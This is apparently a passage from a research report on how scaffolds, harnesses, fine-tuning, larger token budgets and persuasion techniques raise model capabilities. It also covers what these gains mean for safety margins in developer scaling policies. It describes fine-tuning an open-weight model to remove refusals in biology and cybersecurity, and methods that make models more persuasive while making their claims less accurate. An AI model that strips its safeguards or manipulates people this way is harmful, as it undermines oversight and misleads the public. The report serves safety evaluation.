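Changing the scaffold raised Opus's score by 28 points. Keeping the ReAct scaffold and upgrading the model from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model here, to Opus, its largest, raised the score by about 24. The scaffold change had almost no effect on GPT-5.5's score. Planning first lowered Haiku's score, which would be a gain below 1 in compute terms.

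The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out the runs with the software error. When Starace counts those runs as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The error tended to occur after the software had dropped earlier steps from the conversation, which happens in longer runs, so leaving these runs out may remove harder questions. The true gap probably lies between the two figures.

The ReAct agents also had different tools from the others, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the effect of the loop's structure. Opus's scores with these two differed by just 1 or 2 points, so the tools may account for much of its gap between ReAct and the other scaffolds. Haiku's scores differed by 26 points and Gemini's by 11, in opposite directions, which is good evidence that structure can matter too.

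Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. This fits the view that the narrowing on SWE-bench Verified is at least partly due to its tasks becoming easy for the models.

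A better scaffold doesn't always raise inference costs. Across the five models, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, while the scaffold that planned first averaged 6.4. Gemini with that scaffold was the most accurate combination and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found still larger cost differences in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests 18 models on several agent benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the price. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the model did. They can't tell from their data which part of a scaffold is responsible, and the specialised scaffolds may work well only on the benchmark they were designed for.

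Gundlach and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the model. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others, but on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold helped every model they compared. Researchers would therefore need to report a scaffold's compute-equivalent gain for a specific model and task.

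### Memory in the harness

The choice of baseline matters most in recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's context-management features.

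The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises the conversation when it grows too long. Depending on how much thinking ARC Prize allowed, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% without these features and from 96.7% to 99.9% with them. Its best run cost about $19,000 with them, compared with $26,000 without them.

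OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect two months earlier. It explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work the game out again on every turn. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the conversation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

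Comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness mixes up the effects of a new model and a new harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. In the standard harness, upgrading from Sol to Astra added 55 percentage points. Changing the harness then added 37 more, almost all that was left to gain, so the new harness might have added more on a harder test.

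ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness shows what a model can do. ARC Prize prefers the standard one for comparing developers because every model faces the same conditions, and it argues that a truly general AI should succeed in it. OpenAI argues that its models are trained and sold with their reasoning preserved, so a harness that discards it understates what they can do. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize confirmed the effect in its own tests. The higher score is more relevant for predicting when a capability will cross a threshold, because anyone who uses OpenAI's recommended settings can get it. The difference is harder to describe as a gain from an enhancement, because the weaker set-up discards reasoning that OpenAI trained its models to use.

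### How far published evaluations lag

Many published evaluations are further from the best available set-up than these comparisons. *Frontier Lag* audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. According to Starace's summary of the audit, the median paper tested a model 10.85 points below the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The same gap probably represents a longer delay for papers from before September 2024, when the frontier was moving more slowly.

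The index measures the model, so this lag doesn't include losses from a weak scaffold or from switching off reasoning. *Frontier Lag* separately scores how each paper reports its elicitation, but its checklist can assess only what authors wrote down. A large lag doesn't prove a paper wrong. Some of the audited medical papers were submitted to their journal in early 2023, when GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4 were the frontier and no reasoning setting existed. *Frontier Lag* leaves open whether a current model with reasoning and tools would succeed where such papers report failures.

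## Fine-tuning and safety margins in biology and cybersecurity

Few researchers have tried as hard as they could to raise a model's abilities in a dangerous domain, and fewer have published the results. OpenAI did both in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download the parameters of this open-weight model and train it further, and OpenAI can't recall it. Testing only the released version would therefore have missed any dangerous abilities that others might add through training.

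### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers could match.

The fine-tuning aimed to stop the model refusing dangerous requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little effect on the model's general abilities. The biology version trained on biology questions with access to a web browser. The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text.

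The main baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model rated High in biology gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models on biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't fine-tune these models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them.

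In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. The released model scored about zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

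In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated networks that each required a sequence of attack steps, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose the best of several proposed actions, but neither added more than four points.

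Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused those tasks, and even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time and found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agent tasks, so a little more training on hacking exercises improved it less.

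The gains were therefore unequal, but part of the difference doesn't reflect ability. A model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of its knowledge, and so would a larger model that also refuses. The compute-equivalent gain over that baseline would be infinite, even though the fine-tuning mostly uncovered knowledge the model already had. The fair baseline is the version without refusals. Wallace and colleagues also tested this version, but the study has no scores from plain models of several sizes, so neither domain's gain can be converted into training compute.

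Some of the biology ability that gpt-oss lacks might come only from pre-training. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology text out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that halving. Adding the text back therefore might not help an attacker much quickly, though Wallace and colleagues say that more pre-training could still help. They also say they may have underestimated the worst case because their scaffolds were simple and their training sets were small.

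### What larger token budgets reveal

Cybersecurity gains were small for earlier models but larger for later models given bigger token budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests, run with the security company Irregular, of models released through November 2025. Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

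At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore afford the extra tokens far more easily than the fine-tuning run that Wallace and colleagues imagined.

The effect is also large when measured as a time horizon, which AISI calculates for an 80% chance of success instead of METR's 50%. For the best recent models, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase from 20 times the budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of model progress.

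The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which took about 12 hours when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described it in May. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the 2.5-million limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with the limit in place. The suite can barely distinguish such models, and AISI kept the limit partly because it could not calculate horizons without one.

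AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks without active defenders, leave more room for improvement. One of them, The Last Ones, would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's second range, which the earlier checkpoint had not solved. Further training by the developer can therefore make a model's safety test outdated, even without changes by outsiders.

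The nearest comparable evidence for biology comes from medicine. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models the same scaffold and very large token budgets on several benchmarks. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens increased scores by about 0.3 points. In AISI's cyber challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

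The lack of tools on HealthBench doesn't fully explain the difference. The models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but a larger budget raised their scores by about 12 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. A model can't check a medical answer this way. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers didn't improve scores in biology. But medical advice is a poor stand-in for laboratory work on pathogens, and neither result shows what a model could do with feedback from real experiments.

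Fine-tuning helped more in biology, while larger budgets seem to help more in cybersecurity. The two comparisons use different models and tests, so they can't show which domain gains more overall, but they suggest that a domain can gain little from one enhancement and a lot from another.

### How Anthropic wrote the margin

A developer can test a model only with the enhancements available at the time. To allow for later ones, it can leave a safety margin by treating the model as dangerous while it is still some distance below the capability threshold. Training compute is a natural unit for that distance. With a fourfold margin, the model passes only if an unenhanced model would need at least four times as much training compute as the tested model did to cross the threshold.

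Anthropic (2023) included a safety margin measured in effective compute in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to match safeguards to a model's capabilities. Its tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Anthropic would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

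The sixfold buffer was mainly meant to let training continue during tests. Suppose the threshold is at effective compute T and a model is tested just below the warning level, T/6. If its developer keeps training until the next test, the model reaches four times that level, or two-thirds of T, which leaves a margin of only 1.5. A new enhancement equivalent to doubling the training compute, about the gain from METR's own work on GPT-4 in its 2024 experiment, would take the model over the threshold. If training had ended at T/6, the model would have the full sixfold margin.

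Anthropic accounted for known enhancements separately, by counting a model as dangerous if it could reach the threshold with the best available post-training techniques for less than 1% of its training cost. For a $50 million training run, the limit would be $500,000, at most half the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker. The company also wrote that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer because of the pace of progress in post-training.

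Later versions replaced the numerical buffer with an argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Two numbers remained as triggers for full testing: a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, and six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

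Anthropic explained that it set the six-month trigger in calendar time because it had no metric that could measure these improvements more precisely. Compute-equivalent gains are meant to provide such a metric. A calendar trigger also treats every domain alike. If someone publishes a powerful enhancement for one domain a month after a full test, the trigger doesn't require another test for five more months, although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order one sooner.

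The fourfold trigger could also miss unequal gains because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training as a weighted average over several sets of data, such as coding and science. Suppose a better training method has the same effect as using twice the compute on data with 90% of the weight and 30 times the compute on the rest. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the gain is about 2.6-fold, below the trigger. The domain with the 30-fold gain could cross its threshold without prompting a full test.

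Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but not for cyber operations, which it placed under "ongoing assessment". A safety margin in compute means little in a domain where nobody has specified the capability level a model must stay below.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February 24, dropped both testing triggers from its main text. It kept capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, and added one for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage. None of these thresholds is specific to cybersecurity. The policy kept the existing protections against misuse of biological knowledge and theft of the model. In place of the triggers, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every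 three to six months, and a separate discussion whenever it publicly released a significantly more capable model.

The change makes the policy more flexible, because a Risk Report can discuss an enhancement that matters in only one domain, but it also removes a number that outsiders could check. The consequences of crossing a threshold changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 firmly commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, still has a main section on Risk Reports.

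### Applying the enhancement before the test

For gpt-oss, OpenAI came closer to testing the effects of fine-tuning directly than to leaving a safety margin for them. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes testing for a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuned versions and concluded that they did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

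Fine-tuning for a specific domain has a clear advantage when gains differ between domains. A developer who fine-tunes for biology measures the effect in biology and doesn't have to guess it from mathematics or coding. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning when it bases its elicitation target on what a motivated bad actor could achieve.

Direct testing covers only enhancements that the testers know about and try. Wallace and colleagues didn't add a numerical allowance for later ones. Such an allowance matters most for an open model, which will remain available for years. Part of their argument was that most gpt-oss results were below those of o3, which was itself below High. But nobody knows how much more training compute o3 would have needed to reach High, so the comparison doesn't show how large an enhancement gpt-oss could receive and still stay below it. AISI's later results with bigger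 budgets show why that uncertainty matters in cybersecurity.

Safety margins work best when testers also apply enhancements during testing. The margin shouldn't include gains from enhancements the testers have already applied. Suppose the enhancements available over a model's lifetime are together equivalent to a 30-fold increase in training compute, and the test included a set equivalent to a 15-fold increase. If the gains multiply, the margin has to cover only the remaining factor of 2. A margin in compute therefore has no clear meaning unless the developer also reports how thoroughly it elicited the model's capabilities.

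### A fourfold margin with unequal gains

Suppose a developer applies a fourfold safety margin in two domains, and in both an unenhanced model would cross the threshold at training compute T. The developer releases a model trained with T/4, the most the margin allows. Someone then publishes an enhancement equivalent to 2 times the training compute in the first domain and 30 times in the second, which is about the size researchers have estimated for persuasion.

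The released model has a training compute of T/4. The enhancement lowers the first domain's threshold to T/2, so the model remains safe there. It lowers the second domain's threshold to T/30, which the model exceeds by a factor of 7.5. Here the gain is the factor by which the enhancement reduces the compute needed to reach the threshold. This can be smaller than the published figure.

The table compares three rules, with the model trained to the limit that each rule allows in each domain.

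| Margin | First domain, gain of 2 | Second domain, gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold in both | Below the threshold by a factor of 2 | Past the threshold by a factor of 7.5 |
| Thirtyfold in both | Below the threshold by a factor of 15 | At the threshold |
| Twofold in the first, thirtyfold in the second | At the threshold | At the threshold |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the fourfold rule's error in the second domain equals about ten and a half months of progress. The thirtyfold rule avoids this error, but it requires the developer to add safeguards in the first domain about 14 months before the enhancement makes them necessary.

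Using a separate margin for each domain avoids both errors if the gains are known in advance, but it doesn't always let the developer train a larger model. If crossing either threshold would stop training altogether, the second domain sets the limit at T/30 regardless of the first. Separate margins help when safeguards can also differ by domain, for example when the developer can restrict answers about pathogens without restricting programming help.

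### One margin or several

A single safety margin for all domains is easy to state and hard to manipulate. The developer tracks one quantity, and staff can agree before a training run when to stop and test. With separate margins, a company under pressure to release a model could argue for a smaller margin in whichever domain was delaying the release. The available estimates are too few and too noisy to settle such an argument.

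A margin tailored to a domain could have quickly become wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI's results would have supported a larger margin for biology and a smaller one for cybersecurity. Within months, AISI was finding large gains in cybersecurity from bigger token budgets. Ord cites a rate at which 1,000 times as much inference compute is equivalent to 100 times as much training compute. If that rate also holds for hacking, AISI's 20-fold larger budget is equivalent to about 7 times as much training compute. That is more than the fourfold margin in the example and slightly more than the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

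The argument for separate margins is that no single margin suits every domain when gains differ this much. A margin based on the typical gain is too small for the domains with the largest gains, while one based on the largest gain triggers safeguards long before most domains need them. Anthropic anticipated this problem in version 2.2, warning of a possibly long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk. It would then have to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A larger margin lengthens that period and makes it more tempting to loosen the rule.

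A reasonable compromise is a common minimum safety margin for all capabilities, with larger margins where there is good evidence of a large gain. Weak evidence of a small gain would not justify going below the minimum. Under this rule, OpenAI's 2025 results would have left the cybersecurity margin at the minimum, and AISI's later results would have raised it.

The developer would also need to revisit the margins when models change. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, and that the growth of cyber horizons over the past year looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A margin that was large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next, even without new enhancements.

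## Persuasion and social manipulation

The 30-fold gain in that example is roughly what the best data on persuasion imply, mainly because extra training compute makes models only slightly more persuasive.

To measure how persuasive a model is, researchers have to ask people for their opinions before and after the model tries to change them, whereas a computer can mark answers to mathematics problems. These experiments need many participants, and few test enough model sizes to show how persuasiveness rises with training compute.

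### An experiment with 19 models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 participants, all paid UK adults recruited through the survey website Prolific. Some people took part more than once, so the total covers 42,357 individuals.

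Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations could last 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, and it was about 10.6 points for the frontier models of early 2025.

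A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by about 3 points more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' immediate effect remained.

### Returns to training compute

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasiveness scales with training compute in 17 models that had received no training aimed at persuasion. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, took 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and the largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line.

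That slope mixes models with very different post-training. To remove this difference, the researchers gave a set of open models the same fine-tuning on 100,000 general conversations. Among these models the slope was 1.83 points, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Among models that kept their developers' own post-training it was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there was no reliable benefit from compute. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which probably took about 5 times as much compute to train, moved them by 10.5 points, and Grok-3, which probably took about 12 times as much, moved them by 9.1.

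An earlier experiment suggested that the returns to model size might soon stop. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on 10 American political issues and showed them to part of a sample of 25,982 US adults. The messages' persuasive effect rose by 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in a model's parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm).

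This figure is per tenfold increase in parameters, so it must be converted to compute before it can be compared with the slopes for conversations. If all the models had trained on the same amount of text, compute would grow in proportion to parameters, and the slope would also be 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the text had grown in proportion to parameters, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, ten times the compute would mean about 3.2 times the parameters, and the slope would be about 1.45 points. The slopes for conversations, 1.59 and 1.83, are between these two values.

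Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models wrote more persuasive messages. They scored each message on features such as length, readability and emotional language, and on "task completion", meaning whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Once they adjusted for it, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The largest models already had perfect task completion scores, so the researchers expected that further scaling would do little to make written messages more persuasive.

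Conversations may leave more room for improvement than single messages, because a model that can write a coherent message still has to answer objections. The straight line in the 2025 data fits this view. However, a ceiling near the frontier could explain the nearly flat slope among developers' own models, and differences in post-training could also produce it by chance. The data can't separate these explanations.

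### What each technique adds

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make models more persuasive without more pre-training. They used supervised fine-tuning to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to serve as a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

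On two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-405B, using a reward model to choose replies added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. On models from OpenAI and xAI, reward-model selection added 0.63 points on average and nothing in one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that extensive post-training makes a model's replies more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

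They also gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The simplest was an instruction to be as persuasive as it could. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence did best, with an effect 2.29 points larger than the simplest prompt's, and the next best prompt's effect was 1.37 points larger than the simplest prompt's. Two strategies from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simplest prompt. Moral reframing ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing starts by drawing out the listener's views.

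Personalisation added 0.43 points. The researchers gave the persuading model or the reward model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, age and party. The largest difference came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not express these improvements as compute-equivalent gains, but dividing each one by the slope and raising 10 to that power gives the gain. For reward-model selection on open models, the gain is 10^(2.32/1.59), or about 29 times. The last column of the table shows the gains calculated with the slope at each end of its interval.

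| Technique | Points added | Gain with a slope of 1.59 | Gain with a slope of 2.13 or 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | 3.50 | about 160 | 44 to 1,900 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | 2.32 | about 29 | 12 to 147 |
| Information prompt instead of the simplest prompt | 2.29 | about 28 | 12 to 140 |
| Next-best prompt instead of the simplest prompt | 1.37 | about 7 | 4 to 19 |
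| Reward-model selection, frontier models | 0.63 | about 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.9 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | about 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26 (not significant) | about 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.8 |

The ranges allow for error in the slope but not in the points added, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, every row uses the same slope, so the order of the techniques doesn't depend on it.

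For reward-model selection on open models, the better slope is probably 1.83, since it comes from models with the same general fine-tuning. It implies a gain equivalent to about 19 times as much training compute, with a range from 11 to 43. A direct comparison suggests a gain at least as large. In the same study's 2025 preprint, Llama 3.1-8B had an estimated effect of about 6 points without the reward model and 9 with it. With the reward model, it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 51 times as much training compute.

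However, the reward model that picked the small model's replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a much larger model, so this enhancement requires access to a model of that size at every turn of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the result as a sign that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible if a small reward model works about as well, but they didn't test one.

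The 160-fold gain for the newer GPT-4o is the least reliable of the large figures. It implies a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 13 times Grok-3's, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. It is safer to say that OpenAI's update was equivalent to more than 12 times as much training compute. Grok-3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o and was only slightly more persuasive than the August version, while the March version was more persuasive than both. Even this bound assumes that xAI's post-training did not make Grok-3 unusually unpersuasive.

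### What the flat slope contributes

These gains are large mainly because persuasiveness rises slowly with training compute. Reward-model selection made open models about a third more persuasive, and the information prompt added 27% to the simplest prompt's effect, which are useful but moderate improvements. By comparison, ten times more training compute adds only 1.59 points to a frontier model's 10.6, or 15%. If persuasiveness rose twice as fast with compute, every gain would fall to its square root, so a 29-fold gain would become about 5-fold and a 160-fold gain about 13-fold.

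The gains are not simply an artefact, as the gain of 1,200,000 for Minerva probably was. The slope is clearly above zero, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured it over nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. With a gain of 29, Llama 3.1-8B would match a plain model trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range of plain models they tested. A developer who wanted the extra 2.3 points from pre-training alone would need something like 20 or 30 times the compute.

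The slope from developers' own models can't be used in the same way. Its interval includes zero, and dividing the 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o by the slope of 0.32 gives a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 90 billion. Among finished commercial models, training compute is currently a poor guide to persuasiveness. Developers' post-training choices matter more, and the public knows little about them.

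### Facts as the main lever

The information prompt did well because it led the models to make more checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims with GPT-4o, whose counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation went with an increase of 0.30 points in persuasion. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

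The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among developers' own models. But reward-model selection led open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, far less than the 2.32 the researchers observed. The rest presumably came from which claims the models made or how they presented them. The prompts also changed more than the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't show that adding facts alone would have the same effect.

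Gains in persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to fact-check claims and found that 81% of all claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. Reward-model selection lowered the share by about 2 points on open models, and OpenAI's update to GPT-4o lowered it by about 13. Supervised fine-tuning made claims about 5 points more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

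To estimate the techniques' maximum combined effect, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and it was 26.1 among participants who had initially disagreed. The AI models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Part of the 6.5-point difference from the average comes from choosing the best models, so the difference doesn't measure the gain from enhancements alone.

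### Another attempt at fine-tuning

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reached a different result on supervised fine-tuning. They trained a version of Llama 3.1-8B in three stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate web pages that promote conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused instructions to write persuasively. In the second, it trained on arguments that Anthropic had published. The third used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that changed opinions more.

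The average change of opinion on the rating scale was 0.10 after the first stage, 0.18 after the second and 0.19 after the third. The second stage's improvement of 0.30 standard deviations was statistically significant. The third stage brought no significant improvement, possibly because its argument pairs came from the same data as the second stage's and the model had little left to learn from them.

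The two studies started from different models, which could explain why only one found a benefit from fine-tuning. The open models that Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned could already hold a reasonable conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model they had just trained on conspiracy pages, so the second stage may partly have undone the damage from the first. Their study therefore gives little reason to expect the same benefit for an ordinary model. They also did not preregister their study, and they measured readers' opinions only immediately after reading.

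GPT-4 is probably a poor baseline for estimating a gain from these results. The small model beat it after the second stage, and GPT-4 took about 28 times as much training compute, so applying the rule for lower bounds mechanically would give a large gain. But GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did, even though Dalmiere and colleagues prompted it to persuade and gave it each reader's profile. In the 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a version of GPT-4 to be among the more persuasive models, so its failure here probably reflects its prompt or the format of the study.

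### Models against expert persuaders

A compute-equivalent gain compares one model with another, but it doesn't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as out-arguing skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people in text conversations about ten UK policies. The models used the information prompt from the earlier work.

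The experts were either laypeople who had reached the final group in a four-round persuasion tournament or debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned bonuses based on how they compared with the models. The debaters also chose the positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
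|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement of about 1 point in persuasion was not statistically significant.

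A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while a model's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers held the models to replies of about 51 words and delays of about 92 seconds, their advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. So the models' lead over human experts came largely from how much they could write, which fits the finding about information in the 2025 study.

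These limits lowered the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. On the 2025 slope, lifting them is equivalent to using about 440 times as much training compute, although it takes no additional training. The 440-fold figure should not be taken literally, because it combines two studies with different issues and models. It still shows that a persuasion result can depend heavily on settings unrelated to training scale, such as the length of replies.

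In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising company at raising real donations to Save the Children. Persuading people to give money is a harder test than getting them to change a rating on a scale.

### Paid participants and human resistance

Most of this evidence comes from paid participants, which probably inflates the effects. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study that they don't know how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with a model. Their sample also wasn't representative of the UK, though weighting it to match the population by age, sex and education barely changed the results.

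This matters less for the compute-equivalent gains than for the effects themselves. If all the effects in everyday life were a third of those in the experiments, the points that an enhancement adds and the points that tenfold compute adds would both shrink to a third. The ratio between them, which determines the gain, would stay the same. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related argument that the relative effects of different techniques probably generalise better than their absolute size.

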